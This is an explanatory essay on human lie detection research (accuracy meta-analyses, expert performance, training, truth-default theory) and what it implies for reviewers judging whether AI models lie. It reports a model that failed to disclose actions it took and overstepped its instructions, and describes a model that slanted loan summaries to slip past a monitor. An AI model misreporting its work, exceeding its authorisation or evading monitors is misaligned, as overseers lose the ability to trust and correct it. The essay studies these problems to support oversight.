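# What human lie detection research implies for overseeing deceptive AI

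## What do lie detection experiments measure, and when does an AI lie?

Lie detection research is the branch of psychology that studies how well people distinguish lies from truths and what helps them do it. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true. Deception is broader and includes any way of causing a false belief to serve some end, including omission and misleading emphasis. For most of its history, the field studied statements made by people. Developers of language models, the programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, now face a similar problem because they need to tell whether a model is lying.

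People still review many AI outputs. They rate answers during training, approve code and reports before anyone acts on them, and audit models before release. These reviewers must decide whether to accept what a model states about the world or about its own work, and developers' own tests show that some of those statements are deceptive. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it "communicates back to the user" about the work it has done. The same article relays a Wall Street Journal report that internal tests had found more deception than in the model's predecessor, including cases in which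 the model did not accurately disclose actions it had taken. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model also went beyond its instructions without checking back. If reviewers judge such accounts about as well as people judge one another, we can use decades of psychology research to estimate roughly how often they will be deceived.

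### The standard experiment

Most of what psychologists know about lie detection comes from one experimental design, used with variations since at least 1941. An experimenter asks people, called senders, to tell some lies and some truths. For instance, a sender might describe a friend honestly, then describe someone she dislikes as though she liked him. Strangers watch or listen to recordings of these statements and mark each one as a lie or a truth.

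*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents of this kind, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. In the typical study, 41 judges each assess 16 senders, who each make one 52-second statement. Judges usually both see and hear the sender. In 94% of the samples of judges, they had no exposure to the sender beforehand, and in only 9% was the sender talking to the judge. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges, gave them polygraph records or had them judge people they already knew, so their figures describe unaided judgement of a stranger after a brief encounter. Stakes tend to be modest. About four in ten samples of judges faced senders with a special reason to want to succeed, and barely one in eight had any incentive to judge correctly.

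In 343 of the 384 samples, exactly half of the statements were lies. The judges averaged about 54% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The design's great strength is that the experimenter arranged the lies, so nobody has to guess which statements were lies or whether the sender knew they were false.

### What the scores mean

A single percentage hides a good deal. Suppose that two judges, Anna and Ben, each assess 100 truths and 100 lies, with these invented results:

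| Judge | Truths judged true | Truths judged lies (false alarms) | Lies judged true (misses) | Lies judged lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Anna and Ben each judged 100 truths and 100 lies. Anna's truth accuracy, the share of truths she judged true, is 70%, and her lie accuracy, the share of lies she judged to be lies, is 40%. Ben's truth accuracy is 40% and his lie accuracy is 70%. Both got 110 of 200 statements right, or 55%, yet an employer who wanted to catch liars would choose Ben, while one who wanted to avoid false accusations would choose Anna. Anna called 130 statements true when only 100 were, so she has a truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Ben leans towards disbelief, having called only 70 statements true.

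What they share is discrimination, the ability to separate lies from truths apart from any leaning towards one answer. A common measure of it is d′ (read "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of lies judged lies) − z(share of truths judged lies)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. For Anna this gives −0.25 − (−0.52) = 0.27, and for Ben 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths scores zero, however trusting or suspicious. In about a quarter of the samples in the meta-analysis, judges rated honesty on a scale instead of giving a verdict. For those, researchers subtract the average rating of lies from the average rating of truths and divide the difference by a standard deviation.

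Across studies, Bond and DePaulo found that groups of judges who were more accurate on lies tended to be less accurate on truths (a correlation of −0.53). They attribute this to differences in suspicion, since groups that caught more lies mostly did so by calling more statements lies. A rise in caught lies alone therefore doesn't show that judges got better at telling lies from truths.

The base rate, the share of judged statements that are lies, can distort scores just as badly. If Anna and Ben judge 1,000 statements exactly as before, but only 50 are lies, Anna gets 68.5% right and Ben 41.5%. A third person who believes everything gets 95%. Anna calls 305 statements lies, and 20 of them are. The standard experiment hides these effects by using equal numbers of lies and truths, an even split that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes as "ubiquitous".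 A reviewer of AI outputs cannot rely on an even split and usually does not know the base rate.

One remedy is to average truth accuracy and lie accuracy with equal weight, whatever the mix of truths and lies. Bond and DePaulo scored their studies this way. Researchers who test automated lie detectors on AI systems use the same measure and call it balanced accuracy, which makes the two literatures easier to compare.

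### How a language model learns what to state

A language model is a large network of numerical settings. Developers first adjust these settings on an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next word well. It can then continue any text, true or false. To turn it into an assistant, developers have it produce several answers to a question, ask people which ones they prefer, and adjust the settings to make answers like those more likely. Often a second model, trained on these human ratings, takes over the rating because it can rate far more answers than people can.

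Training a model on raters' approval favours right answers when the rater can tell them from wrong ones, and otherwise favours answers that look right. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, warn that models may come to "optimize for appearing aligned rather than being aligned". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly worry that a model may learn to be convincing to an automated rater. They think a learned reflex explains such behaviour better than a plan to deceive. The distinction matters little to a reviewer who accepts the wrong answer, but it matters a good deal to anyone looking for a trace of the lie inside the model.

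Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Current models use this text to work through hard problems and do much worse without it. It also gives overseers a running record from before the answer, which a human witness never supplies. OpenAI lists monitoring chains of thought among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. The chain of thought is useful evidence, though it does not always match the computation that produced the answer.

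### When a false statement is a lie

For an AI system, a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model internally represents as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie similarly, as a false statement that the model believes to be false. As the paper points out, this is broader than everyday usage, which normally requires an intent to deceive. But the definition is also strict, because the model must know, in the same context where it makes the statement, that the statement is false.

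Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behavior. Using "belief" this way doesn't imply that the system is conscious. In their view, an explicit internal representation is perhaps enough for belief, but a system might have beliefs in this practical sense without one. Detectors that read internal states, however, can work only if the system has such a representation.

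Most false statements by language models are not lies. A model may get events wrong because they happened after its training text ends, which is an error. Invented facts, called hallucinations, are usually errors too; Chen and colleagues attribute them to a lack of capability. But a model that internally represents a reference as made up and presents it as real has lied, even if the reference looks exactly like one invented by mistake. Searching for the reference will show a reviewer that it doesn't exist, but not whether the model lied.

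It is harder to decide whether a model is lying when it plays a role. An actor says false things to an audience that knows they are false. Smith and colleagues took a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent who has kept quiet about an incident at a secure facility. The President arrives and asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would score as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, as one would in a short story. When the researchers asked Gemini for the most likely job of the person who wrote such prompts, it very often named AI research, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users. This suggests that Gemini treated the scene as fiction, although being asked about the author may itself have prompted the idea that the scene was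 invented.

The other half of the definition requires the speaker to make the statement as if it were true, which also rules out some cases. In an early version of another test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a warning that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan. These answers hardly count as lies, because the model immediately disclosed that they were false.

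Omission and emphasis pose the opposite problem, because they can deceive without a false statement. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the loan decisions. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Every sentence of such a summary might pass a fact check. A model's report on its own work can also mislead by leaving out a step, and some of GPT-6.1 Astra's undisclosed actions may be examples of this.

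Researchers faced with cases like these may be tempted to define deception by its effects instead of the model's intent, as Chen and colleagues do, borrowing from the study of animal signals. On their definition, a signal is deceptive when the receiver's belief differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Researchers using this definition don't have to prove intent, but they still have to establish what the sender and receiver believe. Without that comparison, an honest mistake that happened to benefit the sender would count as deception.

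### The model that calls the sky green

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small set of examples) until it answers that the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues use this case to show that the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model is lying. The model may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. It may now represent the sky as green, in which case it is sincerely wrong. Or the training may have taught it to link the question with the answer without any belief about the sky. Smith and colleagues compare this last kind of behaviour to that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened without having any idea what its owner thinks.

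Asking the question again is useless, since all three models answer "green". An investigator could instead test the belief indirectly by asking which paint to buy for a cloudless landscape. If the model recommends blue, the old belief has probably survived in some form. But the answer only shows what the model believes when discussing paint, and a change of context can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so Gemini was being honest when it said "I am Qwen".

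In experiments with people, it is usually clear what the sender believes. A woman who has just watched a theft still believes it happened when an experimenter asks her to deny it. People and animals also have fairly predictable wants, so an observer can often infer their beliefs from their actions. A language model's wants are as uncertain as its beliefs. If the model only converses, an observer has little to compare its statements with except its other statements. Models that run programs and edit files are better subjects in this respect, because their actions can contradict what they say.

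Cooney and colleagues sort the possible evidence of belief into behaviour, internal states and training history, and regard none of them as sufficient alone. For example, training history makes it likely that any model once learned that the sky is blue, but fine-tuning may have overwritten that belief. The chain of thought can be far more direct. If a model writes "the sky is blue, but I should answer green", there is little doubt about what it believes. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the model is not lying. A researcher who relies on written reasoning alone will label as honest every lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal, and so can't test whether a detector catches those lies.

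Verifying that an AI lied is circular, because a researcher must first show that the model believes the contrary of what it said, which is already a kind of lie detection. Any collection of verified AI lies therefore contains only lies that some method could expose, and a detector that does well on them may do worse on other lies. Even the existing collections are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or conceal, and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they deny.

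## How accurate are people, and do professionals do better?

When the speakers are people, experimenters know which statements are lies, so they can measure judges' accuracy without first having to work out what the speaker believes. Bond and DePaulo found 292 samples of judges who had classified each statement as a lie or the truth. Average accuracy across the samples was 53.98%, with a range from 31% to 73%. Half of the samples scored between about 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%.

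Chance accounts for much of that range. A few dozen judges who each assess a handful of statements will often score some way above or below their true ability. Bond and DePaulo estimated that chance produced 45% of the variance between samples. The standard deviation of the scores was 6.1 percentage points, which fell to 4.5 after they removed the chance part. If true accuracy follows a bell curve, it lies between 49.5% and 58.5% in about two-thirds of research settings, and a setting with a true accuracy of 70% would be three and a half standard deviations above the mean. Results also sit closer to the average in studies with more judgements, as expected if chance causes much of the spread. In the largest study, 161 judges each assessed 64 statements, and 54.3% of their 10,304 verdicts were correct.

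### What 54% amounts to

In the 207 samples with separate scores for each kind of statement, judges recognised 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies. They called about 57% of all statements true, although in most studies only half were. Putting these averages into the formula for discrimination gives:

d′ = z(0.476) − z(0.387) = −0.06 − (−0.29) = 0.23

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each sample separately and got a mean of 0.24. With that much discrimination, an unbiased judge would get 54.8% right, and the judges in these samples got 54.5%. So when lies and truths are equally common, removing the truth bias would barely change overall accuracy. Accuracy is low because lies and truths seem nearly alike to the judges. If a judge with a d′ of 0.24 were given one lie and one truth, she would pick out the lie about 57% of the time.

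A single verdict from such a judge is weak evidence. In studies where half the statements were lies, 56% of the statements that judges called lies were lies. If only 5% of statements were lies, and people judged lies and truths with their average accuracy for each, they would correctly label about 24 out of 1,000 statements as lies and wrongly label about 367 as lies. Only 6% of their accusations would be correct, barely more than the 5% expected from picking statements at random.

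The same meta-analysis also gives an effect size, d, of about 0.40. Bond and DePaulo call the ability to tell lies from truths nontrivial, and the effect is larger than roughly 60% of those that social psychologists study. The d of 0.40 differs from the d′ of 0.24 because d′ measures the gap between lies and truths relative to how much individual statements vary in how honest they seem, while d measures it relative to how much judges vary in their scores.

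A typical judge assesses 16 statements. Suppose that eight are true and eight are lies. On average, judges call 61.3% of truths true and 52.5% of lies true, a gap of 8.9 points. But a score on eight statements is coarse, because a single verdict moves it by 12.5 points. Luck alone therefore gives the judges' scores a standard deviation of about 17 points. Dividing 8.9 by 17 gives about 0.5, not far from the 0.42 that Bond and DePaulo report for verdicts of this kind. If each judge assessed four times as many statements, the scatter due to luck would halve and d would double, even though nobody had become any better at judging a single statement. (In practice judges also differ in how trusting they are, which widens the scatter and keeps d from growing so fast.)

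An effect size of 0.40 is good evidence that people have some ability to detect lies. But d′ is small, and it is the more useful number for someone deciding whether to accept a particular statement.

### Seeing, hearing and wanting to be believed

Accuracy depends a little on what judges can see and hear. These are Bond and DePaulo's averages across studies, weighted by precision:

| What judges received | Correct verdicts | Statements they called true |
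|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Judges who don't have the speaker's words do barely better than chance. In studies that varied the medium within a single experiment, judges were less accurate with silent video than with sound alone (by 0.37 standard deviations), video with sound (0.44) or a written transcript (0.28). Accuracy did not differ significantly among transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. Few comparisons involved transcripts, with only ten against silent video, so a small advantage from seeing the speaker could have gone undetected. Still, a reviewer who has only a model's text, without a face or voice, is probably not missing much that would help in judging a person.

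Some experimenters gave senders a reason to want to be believed, such as a cash reward. In the 20 studies that compared motivated with unmotivated senders directly, judges were slightly better at telling motivated senders' lies from their truths, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across the whole literature there was almost no difference, with judges correct 53.4% of the time for unmotivated senders and 53.9% for motivated ones. But motivated senders looked less honest. Judges called 53% of their statements true, compared with 57% for unmotivated senders. On silent video the drop was larger, from 54% to 47%. Bond and DePaulo think that people who fear being disbelieved look tense and uneasy, as liars are popularly expected to, whether or not they are lying.

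### Do some people have a gift for it?

People appear to differ very little in their ability to detect lies, so the 54% average is unlikely to be a mix of a few very good judges and many poor ones. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, published in 2008, covered 247 samples and found that judges' scores varied barely more than they would by luck alone. After correcting for chance, Bond and DePaulo put the standard deviation of ability at less than one percentage point. On that estimate, someone better than 97% of the population would have a true accuracy of perhaps 56%. The top scorers did no better than would be expected by luck for the top scorers in groups of that size.

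People differed much more in how readily they believed others than in how well they detected lies. Some people also seem honest and others shifty, regardless of what they are saying. Bond and DePaulo concluded that how credible a speaker seems affects the verdict more than any other difference between individuals, including any skill the judge has.

Other psychologists think that real experts exist but are too rare to show up in such figures. In 2004 Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman announced that they had identified 29 "wizards" of lie detection after testing thousands of people, many of them from professions that deal with liars. The idea seems reasonable, since a study of average chess players would not reveal that grandmasters exist. If researchers could find such experts, they might learn what they attend to and teach it to others.

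Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the results. Suppose 10,000 people each judge 20 statements, and everyone has a true accuracy of 54%. About 150 of them will get 16 or more right, a score of at least 80%. If these 150 then judge 20 new statements, about two will reach 80% again. A couple of people can therefore pass both tests and be counted as wizards even though they are no better than everyone else. To interpret their success, we need to know how many people failed and how many statements each test contained.

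O'Sullivan replied the same year, saying that Bond and Uysal had misdescribed her selection procedure. She also pointed out that experts from the same profession tended to make similar errors, which luck should not produce. Gary Bond, who is not the Bond of the meta-analyses, then looked for experts himself in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008). He showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, and planned to assess any experts twice. He identified two, both correctional officers, who had scored over 80% in the first assessment.

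It is still unclear whether a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. Meta-analyses make it unlikely that there are many, because even a modest number would make scores vary more than they do. Finding one would require testing people repeatedly on statements the tester knows to be true or false, since neither profession nor confidence would identify them.

### Police officers and other professionals

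Bond and DePaulo found little difference in accuracy between experts and other people, even though professionals such as police officers, judges and customs inspectors hear more lies than students do and have more reason to care about them. Their data covered 2,842 people whose work supposedly gave them expertise, including auditors, psychiatrists, job interviewers and some criminals. The experts averaged 54.5% and everyone else 53.3%. Adjusting for differences such as medium and preparation reduced the gap to about half a percentage point. In 19 studies, experts and lay people judged the same statements, which allows a fairer comparison. The lay people did better in those studies by 0.025 standard deviations, a negligible difference.

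Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, used 108 studies with 16,537 participants to examine what distinguishes accurate judges of deception from inaccurate ones. Professionals were about as accurate (55.5%) as students and other citizens (54.2%). Age, education, gender and experience did not predict accuracy. Confidence didn't either, so a judge's certainty is a poor reason to accept the verdict.

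Experience may make people more suspicious without making them better at detecting lies. In 2002 Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin showed detectives interviews in which suspects in mock crimes denied involvement, some truthfully and some not. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) reports that the detectives were no more accurate than students, but were more confident and more often took honest denials for lies. Meissner and Kassin also reanalysed earlier experiments, measuring people's ability to tell lies from truths separately from their tendency to judge statements as lies. Experience and training were associated with a stronger tendency to see lies, but not with a greater ability to detect them. However, the reanalysis had only four comparisons for experience and two for training, and some other researchers have found no such tendency. The evidence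 that professionals are no more accurate than other people is much stronger than the evidence that they are more suspicious.

The 2005 study differed in using confessions, which matters because an officer who thinks a suspect is guilty will take his denial for a lie but his confession for the truth. Kassin and his colleagues had inmates of a Massachusetts prison confess on tape to the crimes that had put them there. Each inmate also invented a confession to another inmate's crime, based on a one- or two-sentence description. The researchers selected five true and five false confessions to the same five crimes, each by a different man, and played them to 61 students and 57 investigators with an average of 11 years in law enforcement.

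| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The students' figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.43. The investigators' d′ was about −0.09, because they believed the false confessions slightly more often than the true ones. Officers with longer service tended to believe more of the false confessions (a correlation of 0.37). So these officers leaned towards believing people were guilty, which led them to accept false confessions, rather than towards disbelieving people in general.

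In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that exactly half of the confessions were false. The investigators' leaning disappeared, but their accuracy did not improve and their confidence did not fall. Telling people the base rate can apparently correct a leaning without helping them distinguish true statements from false ones.

With only ten confessions, a few unusually persuasive inmates could have produced much of the police officers' lower accuracy. The larger body of studies, in which officers and the public tied, is a better guide to how the two compare. But Kassin and colleagues do show that calling professionals "suspicious" oversimplifies how a job can affect their judgement. A reviewer who has spent years looking for faults in AI systems might doubt a model's claim that it behaved well but readily accept its false confession of misbehaviour.

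### What training adds

Unlike experience, training seems to improve accuracy. At least 30 experiments, with 3,614 participants in all, have compared trained judges with an untrained control group. On average, training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Judges assessed about 20 statements each, and on a test of that length, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of around 11 percentage points. The gain is therefore about four points, which would take a judge from 54% to 58%.

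The average conceals large differences. In a few experiments the trained group did clearly worse than the control group, and in others it did better by more than a standard deviation. What the trainers taught explains part of this:

| Content of training | Experiments | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |
| Gestures, voice or both | 10 | 0.28 |
| Only whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
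| A combination of these | 9 | 0.34 |

Training on what the speaker says usually means teaching people to look for features that accounts of real events are supposed to contain, such as sensory detail, reported conversation, spontaneous corrections and admissions of not remembering. The gain of 0.65 corresponds to about seven points and is the most encouraging result in this part of the field, though it rests on seven studies with 683 people. Training on gestures and voice works poorly because those cues reveal little, as a later section explains.

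Training sessions of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect, while longer ones produced gains of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Written instructions worked but lectures or videos on their own did not, perhaps because people could reread the instructions. Gains were nearly twice as large in published experiments as in unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so the published results probably overstate the benefit of training.

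Only 11 of the 30 experiments reported separate results for lies and truths. In these, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The gains depended on which signs people were taught to look for. Judges who learned signs of truthfulness improved by 0.78 on truths and 0.25 on lies. Judges who learned signs of lying improved by 0.55 on lies and not at all on truths, though one unusually successful experiment raised the gain on lies.

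This pattern suggests that training partly makes people more inclined to give whichever verdict they studied the signs of. Jaume Masip and colleagues tested this in 2009 by teaching cues that had no connection with honesty. Participants who learned worthless signs of lying called more statements lies, and those who learned worthless signs of truth called more statements true. This bias cannot explain the four-point gain in overall accuracy, because when lies and truths are equally common, a judge who catches more lies only by accusing more people also misjudges about as many additional truths. But it can easily inflate accuracy on lies, the figure that sellers of training have the most reason to quote.

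Training can also do harm. Kassin and Christina Fong trained observers in the lie detection part of the Reid technique, a method of interviewing and interrogation popular in the United States, and had them judge suspects in mock crimes. The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, and more confident. J. Pete Blair later tested Reid training with interviews from actual theft cases and found a large benefit. The two experiments used different participants as well as different interviews, so it is hard to know which difference explains the conflicting results.

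### Are laboratory lies too trivial to count?

A detective might object that these results come from students lying about whether they like someone, judged by other students who can't ask questions. Aamodt and Custer suggest that people detect deception best when they know how the speaker normally behaves, when the answers are spontaneous and when the speaker faces consequences for getting caught. They note that most of the studies they reviewed lacked these conditions.

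Bond and DePaulo's data allow a rough test of each suggestion. In 21 direct comparisons, judges who had seen the sender before were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who hadn't. Unprepared lies were easier to detect than prepared ones, by 0.14 standard deviations. In direct comparisons, motivation helped by the 0.17 already mentioned, but it made no difference across the literature. These conditions help explain why a real interview might go better than an experiment, but they improve accuracy by a few percentage points at most, from a level close to guessing.

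Researchers have also studied high-stakes lies, including those told by murderers, lies that could harm children and lies told during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for such lies stayed within a few points of 50%, as it did for lies that no experimenter had authorised and for judgements by long-term acquaintances. They observe that occasional reports of about 70% accuracy come from tests with few statements, and from only some of the judges or tests in a study, where high scores are more likely to occur by chance.

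This answers the charge that the whole literature is about white lies, but it doesn't quite settle what happens at the highest stakes. When experimenters motivate senders, they often offer only a modest sum, and losing 20 dollars is far less serious than going to prison. In real criminal cases, researchers often can't be sure who lied, so they have fewer statements they can reliably classify as true or false to test judges on. Higher stakes also might not help. If fear makes both liars and honest suspects look guilty, judges will catch more lies but accuse more honest people, and they may be no better at telling lies from truths.

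Judges also do not become significantly more accurate when they are less passive. In 11 studies that varied whether the sender talked to the judge or to a third party, judges who took part in the conversation did not discriminate significantly better than onlookers. They were also more inclined to believe the sender in the five studies that measured this. Talking to the sender is different from questioning them skilfully, and a later section covers interviewers who plan their questions around evidence they already hold.

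Bond and DePaulo themselves raise a more serious reservation, which is that judges in experiments must decide on the spot from the statement alone. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie rarely mention anything the liar did while telling it. They found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. They also knew about motives, such as who stood to gain, which experimenters take care to hide. The 54% figure therefore measures how well people detect lies from a statement and its delivery, and gives little indication of how well they do with evidence. A reviewer is in the same position as these judges if they have only the model's summary of its work, but opening the files it claims to have changed gives them evidence.

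### Why experience teaches so little

People learn from practice when they find out whether their judgments were right and when they had cues they could have used to judge correctly. People who judge lies for a living often lack both the feedback and the cues.

An officer who believes a good liar usually never learns of the mistake. A customs inspector who searches the bags of travellers she suspects learns which of her suspicions were wrong, but she doesn't find out which of the travellers she waved through were smugglers. A mistaken suspicion can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Kassin and colleagues describe the case of a jogger who was raped and nearly killed in New York's Central Park in 1989. Within 72 hours, five boys aged 14 to 16 had confessed in detail. They retracted their confessions at once and said that the police had coerced them, but juries convicted them on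 the strength of those confessions. Thirteen years later Matias Reyes, a serial rapist already in prison, confessed that he had acted alone, and DNA from the scene matched his account. Until then, the convictions had seemed to confirm the judgment of everyone who believed the boys' confessions. A reviewer who approves a model's plausible but false report can likewise go on thinking the approval was right for as long as nobody checks the work.

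Better feedback would not be enough by itself. In the four training experiments that told judges after each verdict whether they had been right, the gain was only 0.19 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.06 without one outlying study. One reason is that the behaviour they watched offered only weak cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a set of meta-analyses on the cues that judges use, found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and are limited mainly by how weak the cues are. Weak cues are also hard to learn from. An officer whose rule of thumb is right 54% of the time would need about 600 cases with known outcomes, more than most careers supply, before the rule's expected record differed from chance at the usual level of statistical significance.

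Judges who are told only whether they were right also don't learn which feature of the statement they should have relied on. In three experiments, people received both feedback and instruction in particular cues, and the gains were 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50 standard deviations. These results vary too much to support a precise estimate, but all three are well above the gain from feedback alone.

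## Why do people lean towards belief, and does suspicion help?

Judges in lie detection experiments know that some of the statements are lies, yet they call most of the statements true. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people believe even more readily outside the laboratory, where the possibility of a lie seldom occurs to them. Chris Street, a psychologist, thinks people usually lack good evidence either way, so they guess that a statement is true because they know most statements are honest. On both accounts, it is sensible for people to believe one another. Whether it is sensible to believe an AI system depends on how far it resembles people in the ways that make people worth trusting.

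### Belief as the starting state

Levine set out his truth-default theory in a 2014 article. *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (Targow, 2020) reprinted the article in full to support a murder appeal in California. The trial court had made the defence delay its opening statement until the prosecution had finished presenting its case. Targow argued that the jurors therefore had no reason to doubt a key witness while she testified.

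According to Levine's theory, people start by believing what others tell them, without asking themselves whether it might be a lie. A strong enough trigger makes them suspicious, and they then look for evidence. The trigger may be the speaker's obvious motive to lie, shifty behavior, a contradiction in what the speaker says, a conflict with what the listener knows, or a warning from somebody else. It takes more evidence to conclude that someone is lying than to become suspicious, and a listener who doesn't find enough will eventually go back to believing.

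This default differs from the truth bias that experimenters measure, because asking a judge "lie or truth?" is itself a trigger for suspicion. Experiments therefore probably understate how readily people believe. Levine's 2014 article describes a test by David Clare, who had people watch or take part in interviews that contained true and false statements, some of them implausible. Before anyone mentioned honesty, fewer than 5% of participants listed it among their thoughts. Levine's favourite example comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero.

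Levine came to regard this credulity as useful. Checking every statement would be "an unthinkable burden" (Levine, *When to believe lies*), and most statements are honest anyway. People generally lie only when the truth gets in the way of something they want. In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people, the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars accounted for most of the total. Researchers later found the same lopsided pattern in Britain and the Netherlands, and *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) lists a paper that covers seven studies from five continents. These surveys rely on people to report their own lies, and prolific liars may not report them honestly, but the pattern has turned up often enough that it is probably real.

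Levine also thinks that human societies control lying mainly by deterring it. Parents teach their children not to lie, and religions and legal systems forbid it. If deterrence keeps lies rare, people can do well without being good at detecting them.

### Belief as an informed guess

Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* ("adaptive lie detector") that people have no fixed tendency to believe. He distinguishes evidence about a particular statement, such as a confession that it was false, from general knowledge of the situation, such as how often salespeople lie. The weaker the evidence about the statement, the more people rely on general knowledge. Speakers seldom give clear signs of lying, so people mostly rely on the base rate they know from daily life, where honesty is normal. Street's account also implies that people will lean towards disbelief in situations where they expect lies.

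Street and Richardson found that judges who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" showed a truth bias, but that the bias shrank when they could also answer "unsure". That would be expected if many "truth" verdicts are guesses. It doesn't rule out Levine's default, though, because the experimenters had already raised the possibility of lying.

Street makes two further objections to Levine. First, Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads a person to suspect a lie can count as a trigger after the fact, which makes the theory hard to test. Second, if belief were the default, disbelief should take extra mental effort, but in a 1997 experiment suspicious judges judged about as many statements to be lies when they also had a demanding mental task as when they did not.

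Street's account also has difficulties. In a 2013 study, judges who knew what incentive each speaker had to lie were almost perfectly accurate. When they could also watch the speaker, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, so they were letting weak evidence dilute strong evidence. Street answers that his account covers how people weigh evidence about a statement against general knowledge, but leaves open how they combine several pieces of evidence about it. A leaning towards disbelief is also harder to find than he suggests. He cites police officers as an example, but the evidence for this is weak. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, reports that even the most suspicious group in his first experiment was truth-biased, and that he has never seen the opposite bias in his own data.

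The disagreement matters for a reviewer who learns that a model lies in most of its reports. If Levine is right, the reviewer will probably keep accepting more of them than she should. If Street is right, the reviewer will start rejecting most of them, at least when she has no good evidence about the individual report, and the accuracy of her guesses will then depend on how well she has estimated the base rate.

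### How the base rate changes accuracy

In 2001 Hee Sun Park and Levine published a formula for a judge's overall accuracy:

accuracy = (share of truths × truth accuracy) + (share of lies × lie accuracy)

Bond and DePaulo's rounded averages are 61% accuracy for truths and 47% for lies, so if half the statements are lies, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. The table below applies the formula to other mixtures and adds two invented judges. The suspicious judge has the two averages swapped, recognising 47% of truths and 61% of lies, so she tells truths from lies as well as the average judge does.

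| Share of statements that are true | Average judge | Suspicious judge | Judge who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 90% |
| 99% | 60.9% | 47.1% | 99% |

If 99 of 100 statements are true, a judge who believes all of them is right 99% of the time but never catches a lie. The average judge also scores higher as the share of true statements rises, even though she gets no better at telling truths from lies. This is why Levine can say that truth bias makes people more accurate in daily life. But overall accuracy is the wrong goal for anyone whose job is to catch lies.

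The 54% average therefore depends on the experimenters' choice of an even split between truths and lies as well as on the judges' ability. In 2025, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It focused on truth bias, the implications of the even split, and the veracity effect, which is Park's name for the finding that judges are more accurate on truths than on lies.

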